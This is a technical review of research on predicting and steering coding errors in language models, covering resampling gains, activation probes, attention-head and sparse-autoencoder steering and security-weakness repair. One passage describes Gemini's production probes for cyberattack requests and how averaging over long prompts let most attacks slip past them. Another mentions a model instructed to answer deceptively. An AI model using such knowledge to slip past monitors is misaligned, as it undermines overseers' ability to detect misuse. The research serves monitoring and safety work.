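A fresh sample seems the obvious response to a warning, but whether it helps depends on what the predictor has detected. Suppose a model passes a certain task with probability s each time it tries. The gate discards every attempt it flags and accepts the next one. The replacement passes with probability s, so f = s and b = 1 − s, and the formula becomes

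gain = s(1 − s)(TPR − FPR)

where TPR and FPR now refer to repeated attempts at this one task. If s = 0.5, TPR = 0.6 and FPR = 0.3, the pass rate rises by 7.5 points. A predictor that reads only the prompt gives every attempt the same score, so TPR equals FPR and the gain is exactly zero. This applies to Di Cicco's probe, however accurate it is. Such a probe can still save money by sending likely failures to a stronger model before the weaker one has written anything.

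*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) tested whether failure predictors for coding agents detect anything about the particular attempt, using runs of seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The predictors used the text of a run's first 20 steps and reached an AUROC of about 0.62. Counting how many other models had failed the same issue, without using the run at all, gave 0.92. Among runs on the same issue, the predictors scored about 0.60, but knowing only which model was running gave 0.72. The text of the run added nothing measurable beyond the difficulty of the issue and the ability of the model.

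These predictors used only text, and most were simple word-frequency models, so activations may contain information they miss. Miglani and colleagues' probes did separate passing from failing attempts at the same problem, but they were applied to finished answers and did not clearly outperform output probabilities. A probe used to guide resampling should have to show that it can separate attempts within a task in this way.

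Shi and Assunção match each cause of failure with a different response. The system should stop or ask a person if the issue is hard for every model, switch to a stronger model if the current one is weak, and retry only if the same model would often succeed on the issue. Retries could help, since chance variation between attempts explained 42% of the differences in outcome in another set of repeated runs. But an alarm that mostly detects hard issues would trigger retries on the tasks where they are least likely to work. In one system that predicts failure partway through a run, restarting the agent from scratch added only 0.2 points.

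The case for early warnings is stronger when the goal is to save computation. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a system that restarts unpromising runs and uses 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens, with false alarms on 5% of successful runs. Another system stops runs early when a probe on the model's hidden states predicts failure. These systems don't need to know why a run will fail, so a predictor of task difficulty may be good enough.

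Shi and Assunção found a larger gain, 6.91 points over the best single model, from passing failures to a second model. This figure assumes that the system recognises every failure and never escalates a success. The gain comes from the second attempt, since choosing the most suitable model for each issue in advance added only 0.41 points. Escalating to another of the seven models could not have fixed 45% of all failures, because none of the models solved those issues.

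When tests are available, they detect errors better than any of these predictors. A program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, so a system can replace only the programs that fail. For the errors that the tests cover, this sets TPR to 1 and FPR to 0 in the resampling formula and raises the gain at s = 0.5 from 7.5 to 25 points. A developer who already had the tests, as in Tahimic and Cheng's prompts, could run them in a fraction of a second and would not need a warning.

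A failure predictor is more useful when tests are missing, slow or unsafe to run, but even then other signals are easy to get. *HDLFORGE* (2026) describes a system that writes Verilog, a language for designing circuits, and decides after each attempt whether to escalate. The system checks whether the design compiles, how many warnings a code checker gives, how well the design performs in a short simulation and whether it keeps failing in the same place. These signals all come from ordinary development tools, and a probe would have to improve on them to justify the work of building it.

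Human review has the advantage that a false alarm costs time but leaves the program intact. If a review costs c and an undetected error costs L, a flagged program is worth reading when

precision × L > c

assuming the reader finds the error. Suppose an error costs two hours and a review takes ten minutes. Review is then worthwhile at any precision above 8%, far below the 78% that Tahimic and Cheng's steering requires. But if 10% of all programs fail, reading every one of them is also worthwhile, and the predictor helps only by identifying programs that are safe to skip. It is most valuable when failures are too rare for the developer to check everything.

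A warning about a whole program also leaves the reviewer to find the fault. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) examines whether probes can identify faulty lines from the hidden states of each line's tokens. Huang and colleagues' classifier is also meant to flag risky lines. A short list of suspicious lines could help a reviewer more than a small improvement in AUROC.

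### Cost, access and upkeep

The possible responses to a warning differ in more than their success rates.

| Action | Main extra cost | Changes activations? | Work after a model update | Can it spoil a working program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated steering | Very little per token | Yes | Refit the direction, retune its strength | Yes |
| Fresh sample | Another generation | No | None | Yes, unless a test has shown the failure |
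| Running tests | Writing and running them | No | None | No |
| Message to an agent | A model call and the steps that follow | No | Measure its effect again | Yes |
| Stronger model | A more expensive generation | No | Compare the models again | Yes, unless a test has shown the failure |
| Human review | A developer's time | No | None | Rarely |

Steering takes the least compute of these methods, but customers of a closed model cannot apply it because the provider controls the activations. They may not be able to run a probe either. VoS has a milder form of the same problem because it needs token probabilities at every step. Li and colleagues tried replacing these with the confidence expressed in the agent's written output. Gemma's output expressed complete confidence at 86% of its steps, and a trigger based on this measure gained at most about a third as much on AppWorld as one based on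 token probabilities.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in user-facing versions of its Gemini models, drawing on research described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). They monitor the model for requests to help with cyberattacks, not for coding errors, and do not steer it. In tests, they were nearly as accurate as a language model acting as the monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The best arrangement used the probe alone for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8%, to the language model. This matches the third view, which favours using a cheap signal to determine when to run an expensive check.

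The same research shows why a probe that works on short exercises may fail in an agent that reads an entire code base. A linear probe that averaged its readings over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in long ones. A brief attack barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a faulty line in a long agent run could be missed for the same reason. Kramár and colleagues mostly solved this problem by taking the highest reading over short windows of text, and the probe they selected missed 3% of attacks in long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

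When Kramár and colleagues set their probe's threshold, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare. A coding assistant that rarely fails would have a similar reason to limit false alarms, since developers who check many correct programs for nothing may begin to ignore the warnings.

Steering over a long output has its own risks. Yu and colleagues had to let their corrections fade, but Vitenko steered only at paragraph breaks and found that doubts stayed almost completely suppressed from the first paragraph to the fiftieth, while earlier steering barely influenced later tokens. Steering too strongly still caused problems. At the standard strength, Qwen3-1.7B switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at competition problems. At a higher setting, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ran to the token limit in 39% of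 attempts.

A model update changes the activations that a probe or a steering direction depends on. Refitting a probe is usually a small job. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) fits one on 512 passing and 512 failing programs, while its method of searching for a small causal subspace takes several hours on a GPU for each layer. The refitted probe also needs testing on the kind of code it will be used on, since accuracy on one benchmark may not hold on another.

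A steering direction needs more care than an alarm, because an outdated direction can damage programs, while an outdated alarm only misjudges them. Vitenko moved a direction from Qwen3-1.7B to three larger Qwen3 models by fitting a linear map between their activations. Each map used about 47,000 points where both models had read the same text. The right steering strength still ranged from 0.75 to 1.5 times the length of the activation vector and had to be found by trial on each model. A developer who updates a steered code model would need to remeasure the fix and break rates after each update.

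Ordinary instructions need almost none of this upkeep. Vitenko compared steering with a prompt that told the model to solve problems concisely. On easy questions, the prompt cut token use by 37% and steering cut it by 43%, with similarly small losses of accuracy. On harder questions, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.6 points and steering did not raise it. Google's probes are a documented use of internal signals in a commercial product, but neither Kramár and colleagues nor any of the steering studies discussed so far documents a commercial coding product that uses activation steering. The advantages of prompting may help explain this absence.

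## Whether the features that predict failure also cause it

A feature can predict failure without affecting the program at all, because the feature and the failure may share a cause:

feature ← common cause → failure

In that case the feature predicts failures, but suppressing it prevents none of them. A lever needs a direct path:

feature → failure

Task difficulty is the most obvious common cause of a feature's activation and the model's failure. Suppose a model attempts 50 hard tasks and 50 easy ones, and fails 80% of the hard tasks and 20% of the easy ones. A feature that represents difficulty is active on 45 of the hard tasks and 5 of the easy ones. The model then fails 74% of the tasks on which the feature is active and 26% of the others, so the feature is a useful predictor. But if the model doesn't use the feature when it writes code, removing the feature leaves the total at 50 failures.

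Coding style can also be the common cause. A feature that is active when the model is about to write a one-line answer would predict failure on tasks like `char_frequency`, where the one-line answer was wrong. Another possible common cause is an earlier decision by the model. Once earlier layers have selected a greedy algorithm for making change, a later feature may represent that choice without affecting the code. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls representations "epiphenomenal" when they are present in the activations but not causally connected to the output.

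Comparing attempts at the same task, as Miglani and colleagues did, rules out difficulty as the reason a feature predicts failure, but it doesn't rule out style or an earlier decision. Liu checked for difficulty by having the probe for "overthinking" errors read the end of the question instead of the end of the answer. Its accuracy was only 54.4%, near the 50% expected from guessing, so the signal arises mostly while the model answers. Even so, steering along that signal gave no reliable gain, and the probe's confidence about an answer did not correlate with the effect of steering on that answer (r = −0.002).

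### Reading and switching off attention heads

In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao measured prediction and causal effect separately for the same attention heads, the individual units that carry out attention in each layer. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 1,024 heads, with 32 in each of its 32 layers.

They studied five security weaknesses in Python code instead of failed tests. One was path traversal, the file-access flaw from Yu and colleagues' experiments. The others were cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker's script run in another user's browser; code injection, which executes a user's text as part of the program; improper certificate validation, which skips the check that a server is genuine; and unsafe deserialization, which loads data in a format that can run commands when a program opens it.

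The researchers sampled ten programs per prompt, labelled them with CodeQL and built 9,342 pairs of one safe and one vulnerable program. In 4,260 pairs, both programs answered the same prompt, so task difficulty could not distinguish them. The researchers derived the probes and steering directions from these pairs. They used the other pairs, in which the vulnerable program came from a prompt that asked for the weakness, only to measure causal effects.

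To measure prediction, they averaged each head's output over the tokens of a program and trained a linear probe on the result. To measure causal effect, they set the head's output to zero and checked how the model's preference between the two existing programs changed. The preference is

δ = L(safe program) − L(vulnerable program)

where L is the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of the program. The causal effect of a head is the average change in this preference over many pairs:

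Δ = mean of (δ with the head off − δ with the head on)

For example, if L is −0.40 for the safe program and −0.50 for the vulnerable one, then δ is 0.10. If switching off a head changes these values to −0.46 and −0.48, δ falls to 0.02 and Δ is −0.08. A negative Δ means the head was promoting safe code.

Probe accuracy was almost useless for finding the heads with the largest effect. Across the five weaknesses, the rank correlation between a head's probe accuracy and the size of its effect was between −0.072 and 0.023, on a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). The head with the largest effect never ranked higher than about 65th by probe accuracy.

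The test may overstate the separation between predicting failure and causing it, for three reasons. First, the researchers correlated probe accuracy with each head's signed effect. Probes can be accurate both on heads that promote safe code and on heads that promote vulnerable code, so positive and negative effects could cancel in the correlation. Second, they switched off only the 256 heads with the best probes, which excluded most of the range of probe accuracy. Third, they switched off one head at a time, so a head would appear to have no effect if another could take over its function.

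Probe accuracy also gave little basis for ranking the heads on two of the weaknesses. No head reached 65% accuracy for path traversal, while 960 of the 1,024 heads did for certificate validation.

### Steering at the two sets of heads

Yan and Yao then added the same kind of direction, the mean difference between safe and vulnerable programs, at heads chosen by probe accuracy or by causal effect. They tested the steered model on 274 new coding questions, 51 to 70 per weakness, using CodeQL to check whether each program was vulnerable and GPT-4.1 to assess whether it was functionally correct. Each cell below gives the percentage of programs that were vulnerable, then the percentage that were correct.

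| Weakness | No steering | Probe-chosen heads | Causally chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 | 34.3 / 77.1 | 27.1 / 54.3 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 | 52.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 45.1 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 |
| Certificate validation | 5.9 / 41.2 | 9.8 / 55.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 / 58.8 | 23.5 / 70.6 | 19.6 / 54.9 |

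For every weakness, steering at causally chosen heads made the code safer than steering at probe-chosen heads. On average, it lowered the share of vulnerable programs by 20.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for probe-chosen heads. This is good evidence that the causal test finds heads with more influence over the weakness than the probe does.

Steering at heads chosen by intervention lowered average correctness from 57.7% to 51.6%, while steering at heads chosen by probes raised it to 63.7%. A head can be important both for security and for writing code that works. The researchers combine correctness and security in a joint score, C(1 − V), where C is the share of correct programs and V the share of vulnerable ones. Averaged over the five weaknesses, this score was 42.2 for both ways of choosing heads. Steering the whole residual stream at the layer with the best probe did slightly better,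 at 43.6. By the joint score, choosing heads by intervention gave no advantage when steering with a single direction.

Developers want programs that are both safe and correct. The joint score only approximates the share of such programs because it multiplies the two overall rates as if they were independent. If half the programs are safe and half are correct, the score is 25%, but the true share could be anything from 0% to 50%.

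### A second direction for correctness

To recover the lost correctness, Yan and Yao added a second direction and called the method DuoSteer. They first steered the model toward safe code, kept the outputs that CodeQL found safe, and paired correct programs with incorrect ones, which gave about 400 pairs for each weakness. Both programs in a pair are safe, so the mean difference between the correct and incorrect programs should represent correctness rather than security. They again switched off heads to find which ones mattered for this second contrast.

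The output z of each head then changes as follows:

z' = z + αₛ·(vₛ/σ)·gₛ + α꜀·(v꜀/σ)·g꜀

Here vₛ and v꜀ are the head's safety and correctness directions, αₛ and α꜀ are their separate strengths, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's output. The switch gₛ is 1 if the head is among those chosen for safety and 0 otherwise, and g꜀ does the same for correctness. A head in both sets receives both pushes, as 4 of 32 heads did for path traversal and 25 of 64 did for unsafe deserialization.

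The best result was for unsafe deserialization. Vulnerable programs fell from 33 of 51 (64.7%) to none, and correct programs rose from 30 (58.8%) to 48 (94.1%). The number of tasks that passed unit tests, which do not depend on GPT-4.1's judgment, also rose, from 32 to 45. This is the clearest case so far of steering code generation to produce many more working programs.

The size of the gain depends on the sampling temperature. These results come from runs at temperature 0, where the joint score for unsafe deserialization reached 94.1. At temperature 0.7, it rose from 9.7 to 39.6. In a second model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, it rose from 29.2 to 43.2.

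The contribution of the correctness direction is also hard to isolate. Its training pairs came from programs written under safety steering, so it may partly undo errors that this steering introduced. Undoing those errors cannot explain the whole gain for deserialization, where correctness ended far above the unsteered level. For cross-site scripting, though, correctness recovered only from 78.4% to 82.3%, still below the unsteered 90.2%, and for certificate validation the correctness direction changed neither rate. The published results do not include steering with the correctness direction alone. The researchers report that random directions and random sets of heads did not reduce vulnerabilities, but give no figures for these controls.

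Using two directions seems better than using one for both goals. The researchers also built a single direction from the difference between safe, correct programs and vulnerable, incorrect ones, but its joint score was lower than DuoSteer's for every weakness (38.0 for deserialization). At strengths above 3, the model produced empty strings, repeated tokens or text that was not code.

DuoSteer failed on path traversal. Vulnerable programs fell only from 23 to 21 of 70, while correct ones fell from 51 to 43. The joint score dropped from 48.9 to 43.0, although the 95% interval for the change, −13.7 to +2.8, includes zero. Yan and Yao attribute the failure to a safety direction with little causal influence, but their selection method may also have contributed. They tested causal influence by switching heads off, but only for heads that ranked in the top quarter by probe accuracy. No head's probe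 was good for this weakness, so an influential head could easily have been among the 768 they never tested.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and held-out settings

Yan and Yao compared DuoSteer with two ordinary methods. One added a list of pitfalls for the relevant weakness to the prompt, and the other fine-tuned all the model's weights on about 5,000 safe and correct programs that the model had written. The table gives joint scores.

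| Weakness | No change | Prompting | Fine-tuning | DuoSteer, tuned on test questions | DuoSteer, held-out tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 48.9 | 40.4 | 39.3 | 43.0 | 42.0 |
| Cross-site scripting | 40.7 | 72.8 | 21.3 | 79.1 | 75.9 |
| Code injection | 12.5 | 10.2 | 1.1 | 17.2 | 13.4 |
| Certificate validation | 38.8 | 30.0 | 41.0 | 56.0 | 49.8 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 20.8 | 13.8 | 34.5 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
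| Average | 32.3 | 33.4 | 27.4 | 57.9 | 55.0 |

The main results use the number of heads and the steering strengths that scored best on the evaluation questions, which favours any steering method with several settings to try. When the researchers instead chose the settings on 100 other pairs for each weakness, the average gain over the unsteered model shrank from 25.5 points to 22.7, so tuning on the test questions explains little of the gain. But nearly all of the remaining gain comes from cross-site scripting and deserialization, and the gain for code injection fell to 0.9 points. The researchers did not repeat the comparison between probe-chosen and causally chosen heads with settings chosen on separate pairs.

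Prompting reduced vulnerabilities more than DuoSteer did for path traversal and code injection, but it made many programs incorrect. With the deserialization hints, only 15.7% of programs were correct. Fine-tuning increased the share of vulnerable programs for cross-site scripting and certificate validation.

Both baselines were at a disadvantage in the comparison. The fine-tuned model had to handle all five weaknesses at once after a single pass through the data, while DuoSteer had separate directions, heads and strengths for each. The prompting test used one fixed list of hints per weakness. A developer also doesn't always know which weakness a new task is likely to produce, so DuoSteer would need a way to choose among its five settings. Yu and colleagues used probes for that purpose.

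### Sparse autoencoder features that move the output

The SAE features that align with a predictive probe can also differ from those that most affect the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that distinguishes true from false factual statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with an AUROC of 0.98. They told the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, and ranked its 16,384 SAE features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's. They also ranked the features by gradient, which estimates how much a tiny change in a feature would shift the model's preference between the two answers. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

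They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed.

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features with the largest gradient | 5.4% |
| Features that contributed most to the probe's reading | 17.6% |
| Random features | 0.8% |
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |

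Removing the most aligned features changed few answers, even though it took away more than twice as much of the activation vector as removing the features high in both rankings. Choosing features by gradient alone did no better than choosing them by alignment, so a local estimate of causal effect cannot replace an actual intervention. But Tiwari and colleagues chose the most effective set of 16 features by combining how closely each feature aligned with the probe and how active the feature actually was. A feature can point in nearly the same direction as a probe and still contribute almost nothing because it is rarely active. Prediction can therefore help find influential features, as long as the selection accounts for their activity.

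In a test on 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Factual accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The features influenced which answer the model gave, but removing them made "False" more likely rather than correcting errors.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) propose a less compute-intensive way to choose features by their effect. They give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", strengthen one feature and check whether the tokens associated with that feature become more likely. The size of this change is the feature's output score. Its input score measures whether the feature is active on those same tokens in ordinary text. Features rarely scored high on both. In Gemma 2, features in early layers mostly reflected the input and features in late layers mostly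 affected the output, which may be one reason why the features that predict failure often differ from those that can change the output.

Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores makes SAE steering two to three times as effective at getting a model to write about a chosen concept. The baseline for that comparison is an earlier study's SAE steering, which scored lower than their own unfiltered features. Their best filter raised the unfiltered score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds, across several steering methods and tasks, that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer.

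A feature can have a high output score without being useful for reducing coding errors. Tahimic and Cheng's fail-steering feature, which filled programs with the digit 8, would probably score very well because strengthening it makes its associated tokens much more likely. CorrSteer, by Cho and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether a feature can reduce errors, because it keeps a feature only if steering with it raises accuracy.

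### Directions that read well and directions that steer well

A small example shows why a probe that cancels noise can be a poor direction for steering a model. Suppose the model's state has two numbers. The first is correctness plus unrelated noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the noise, so the best probe is (1, −1). But correctness changes only the first number, so the mean difference between correct and incorrect states is (1, 0). Moving the state one unit along the mean difference changes the first number by 1, while moving it one unit along the probe's direction changes the first number by only 0.71 and also changes the second.

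Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for detecting a concept differs from the best direction for steering a model. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference was closer to the best steering direction but scored only 0.60 to 0.89 as a probe. This pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

Their experiment on factual questions also shows that a direction can have a strong causal effect without correcting errors. They gave each model the option to say "I don't know" and sampled five more answers to every question. They called an error uncertain if none of these answers was right and the original wrong answer appeared at most twice, and confident if the original wrong answer appeared at least four times. They then steered the models along a direction for "unknown". The table gives the increase in abstentions,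 in percentage points.

| Original answer | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain error, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident error | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answer | +7 | +3 | +1 |

The direction clearly controls whether the models abstain, and it affects uncertain errors most. But when a model could have answered correctly, steering along the direction was no more reliable at producing the correct answer than steering in a random direction. This is less surprising given that the model had already abstained on 68% to 92% of the questions that Sadeghi and Becker used as examples of "unknown" to build the direction, so it mainly represents declining to answer.

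A code model that declined tasks it was uncertain about would write fewer wrong programs, but its pass rate would stay the same or fall. This could still help a developer who can send the declined tasks to a stronger model. The model would still make confident errors, which developers may be least likely to notice.

### What a causal effect leaves open

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, examined whether a feature with a real causal effect has the same effect each time. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, removes one SAE feature in up to 64 different contexts and records how the scores of all possible next tokens change. Each context gives one vector of changes, Δᵢ. To measure how well n such vectors agree, they average the cosine similarity over all pairs:

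agreement = (1 / n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ), over all i ≠ k

The result is close to 1 if removing the feature always raises and lowers the same tokens, and close to 0 if the changes are unrelated.

They applied this to Gemma-2-2B, in the version without instruction tuning that Tahimic and Cheng also used. One group of features was active across tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a rule given there. Removing nine of these features together lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features that were similarly active left it at 93.6% on average. But only three of the 239 features selected across the tasks and three types of SAE had a consistent direction of effect individually. Features in another group, related to facts about cities, had a consistent direction in only 25 of the 10,632 cases with enough data.

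A feature that helps a model copy must vary in its effect on the output, promoting "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Writing code also involves a lot of copying, such as repeating function and variable names. Hoang and colleagues conclude that fixed steering vectors may not be enough for operations like copying, and that interventions may need to adapt to the prompt. In code, inconsistent effects on tokens don't necessarily count against a feature, because a true correctness feature would have to promote `n` in one program and a different algorithm in another. Their analysis makes it unlikely that one feature could repair programs by always promoting the same tokens, but it does not measure whether steering with a feature raises the pass rate.

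Steering can also have too little effect even at a site that plays a causal role. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) describes a steering test in an artificial reasoning task, at a site whose causal role an earlier intervention had confirmed. The effect grew steadily with steering strength but was never large enough to produce the desired behaviour.

Choosing features or heads by intervention therefore discards those that only accompany failure. In DuoSteer, the heads chosen this way had more influence over security than those chosen by probes. But the selection test measured the model's preference between two finished programs, while steering has to improve programs that the model has yet to write. The drop in correctness under single-direction steering shows how much the two effects can differ.

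Even when steering works, it does not show how the model normally writes good code. Yan and Yao measured how a security hint in the prompt changed the output of the most influential head in cases where the hint turned a vulnerable program into a safe one. For all five weaknesses, the change was almost at right angles to their safety direction, so at that head the hint and the steering vector produced safer code through different changes in the model's state.

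## Which kinds of coding error respond to steering

With the same method, Yan and Yao eliminated unsafe deserialization in one test but barely reduced path traversal. One hypothesis for such differences is that steering helps when a model can produce the right code but doesn't choose it, and fails when the model lacks the solution. If so, steering should help a model that uses SHA-1, an outdated hash function, in half of its programs and the safer SHA-256 in the other half. It should not help a model that writes the greedy algorithm for making change every time because it lacks the correct algorithm.

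The difference is one of degree. Suppose a model writes the right version with probability p, and steering multiplies the odds of the right version by k. The new probability is

p' = kp / (1 − p + kp)

If steering multiplies the odds of a solution by k = 1.5, a probability of 50% rises to 60%, 10% rises to 14%, and 0.1% rises only to 0.15%. Steering that noticeably changes an even choice therefore does almost nothing for a solution the model hardly ever writes.

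The hypothesis becomes circular if successful steering is the only evidence that the model had the solution. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) comes close to this. Steering vectors trained on mathematics problems matched full fine-tuning for nearly all combinations of model and dataset. The researchers assume that a vector can only amplify what the network already contains, and they treat these results as evidence for that assumption. In the few cases where the vector fell short, small trained changes to the weight matrices usually closed the gap. The researchers attribute this to finer control, so the model may have had the solution even when steering failed.

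A fair test therefore needs a separate measure of what the model can do, such as how often it succeeds without steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) describes another measure, which applies the model's final map from activations to token scores at earlier layers to check whether a concept is readable there. Across 24 pairs of simple concepts in five models, this measure correlated with the effect of steering at 0.86 to 0.91. The framework also includes cases where no steering method can work. None of the concepts tested involved writing programs.

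A model's ability to recognise an error is weaker evidence that steering can correct it. Yu and colleagues found that probes distinguished secure from vulnerable code far better than prompting did, and *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that activations often indicate a security flaw while the model is writing it. But a model may represent a flaw without being able to write code that avoids it.

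### Wrong type predictions

In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) tested a model on filling in missing type annotations in Python and TypeScript, where annotations are optional. A type annotation declares what kind of value a variable holds, such as `int` for a whole number. They built the test so that the model had already shown it could give the right answer.

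The researchers started with real programs for which the model predicted the right type. They then randomly renamed variables, renamed types or deleted other annotations, none of which changed the program's behaviour, until the model's prediction became wrong. In one Python file, the model correctly predicted the type `dict` for an argument called `config`, but predicted `Repository` after the researchers renamed the argument `__tmp0`.

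Each original program p⁺ and its edited version p⁻ form a pair. The steering direction at a layer is the average difference over hundreds of pairs:

v = mean of [A(p⁺) − A(p⁻)]

A is the activation at the last token before the type. The researchers added v at five adjacent layers while the model annotated other edited programs. They tested five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each test set had 100 failed tasks, with no type appearing more than four times.

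Steering corrected 50% to 60% of the errors on TypeScript programs with all kinds of edits, depending on the model, and up to 80% when the edits only renamed types. A random vector did much worse, so an arbitrary disturbance doesn't explain the effect. Steering also almost always did better than adding two worked examples to the prompt. A steering direction from TypeScript programs corrected Python predictions nearly as well as one from Python, and the reverse also held.

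Every test task was one the model had failed, so these are fix rates and the break rate is unknown. For a model that predicts 80% of types correctly, a fix rate of 55% gives a net gain only if the break rate is below about 14%. The researchers also plotted test accuracy for every starting layer, and the best layer's accuracy on these 100 tasks will be slightly higher than it would be on new ones.

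Most of the models had probably seen the original files during training, so they may have memorized some of the original types. But v averages over many programs with different types, so it cannot supply the answer for a particular program, which the model must still infer from the code. The result is therefore good evidence that steering can recover a solution the model did not choose, at least when the answer is only a few tokens long.

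The same experiment contains a possible counterexample. Some wrong predictions were merely vague, such as `any`, which accepts every value, or `dict` where the program had the more specific `Config`. Steering helped less when more of a model's wrong answers still passed the type checker (a correlation of −0.69 across 70 combinations of model, language and edit). The model had given the precise type for the original program, so the solution was available, but steering often failed to restore it.

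Lucchetti and Guha conclude that their steering direction activates type prediction but doesn't control how precise the predicted type is. Steering a model toward a solution it didn't choose may therefore require a direction that separates that solution from the particular wrong answer the model gives.

### Unsafe cryptographic calls

Security choices allow a larger test because a model often writes both the safe and the unsafe version. Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026), in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, studied ten ways to misuse cryptographic functions, including fixed keys, short keys, hardcoded passwords and outdated hash functions. They used GPT models to write 12,000 programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python, then made four pairs that differed in layout from each program. Both programs in a pair did the same task, but one used the secure option and the other the unsafe one.

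To build a direction, they averaged the activations over each program and subtracted the unsafe average from the secure one. This gave a repair vector dᵢ for each original program. Some types of repair had vectors 14 to 23 times as long as others, so the researchers scaled each to length one:

uᵢ = dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖

They then looked for directions v, also of length one, along which these vectors have large components. The first maximises

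mean of (uᵢ · v)²

and each later one does the same at right angles to those before it. Squaring removes the sign, so a large value does not mean that the repairs all point the same way. From the first ten directions and their opposites, the researchers chose the one that pointed toward secure code, on average, for the most types of misuse.

They added this one direction to each model for all languages and weaknesses, and generated 6,000 programs from 200 prompts. The columns below give percentages before and after steering. The last column gives the percentage-point gain in secure programs when the researchers tested each weakness with a direction that excluded it.

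| Model | Secure | Secure and valid | Gain on left-out weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1 → 77.1 | 47.5 → 57.2 | 13.2 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 46.3 → 56.7 | 21.3 → 26.5 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2 → 67.0 | 44.8 → 50.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.2 → 69.5 | 50.6 → 52.9 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9 → 68.7 | 55.8 → 60.9 | 6.5 |

Steering in the opposite direction lowered the share of secure programs by 11 to 29 percentage points. An arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to raise that share in one direction and lower it in the other in all five models.

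"Valid" here means that a program parses or compiles and uses the required functions in a connected sequence with suitable arguments. Lu and colleagues did not run the programs against tests, and in a review of 500 outputs, only 76 were suitable for testing. With steering, the share of valid programs fell by 1.7 to 3.2 percentage points in four of the five models. The gain in programs that were both secure and valid was not statistically significant for Qwen2.5-Coder after correction for multiple comparisons. Doubling the steering strength lowered this joint share in four models.

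At least 73% of the gain remained in every model when one weakness was left out of the data, which shows that the direction is more than a collection of ten separate fixes. However, some of the weaknesses are related. Four of the ten repairs replace a predictable value with a properly random one, and two replace outdated hash functions, so leaving out one weakness often leaves a similar one in the data. Lu and colleagues also kept the layer and steering strength they had set using all ten weaknesses.

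These results limit the argument that one average direction cannot serve many repairs. Repair vectors for different weaknesses were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.10 to 0.13 within a language. On new programs, the cosine between a repair and the shared direction averaged about 0.33. By that argument's distance calculation, the best push along a direction with that cosine closes only about 6% of the gap between the unsafe and secure states. Security still improved, probably because steering only had to change the model's choice between two calls it could already write, a choice that doesn't exist when a program needs a different algorithm.

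### Does the starting rate predict the gain?

Lu and colleagues report results for each of the ten weaknesses in each model, which allows a further test of the hypothesis. The next table groups these 50 combinations by how often the unsteered model wrote secure code. The last column is the net reduction in programs that were not secure, as a share of all such programs. The groupings are this report's own calculations from the paper's results.

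| Secure before steering | Combinations | Average gain, points | Reduction in programs not secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 9 | 10.5 | 14% |
| 40–60% | 16 | 10.8 | 23% |
| Above 60% | 25 | 8.6 | 33% |

Steering removed a larger share of the failures when the model already made the secure choice more often. The odds formula fits this pattern fairly well: with k = 1.6, chosen to match the data, it predicts gains of 9.9, 11.4 and 8.0 points at the three groups' average starting rates. But hardcoded passwords account for five of the nine combinations in the lowest group, so the pattern could partly reflect that type of weakness rather than the starting rate. The lowest starting rate was 14%, so none of these combinations tests whether steering helps when the model lacks the secure solution entirely.

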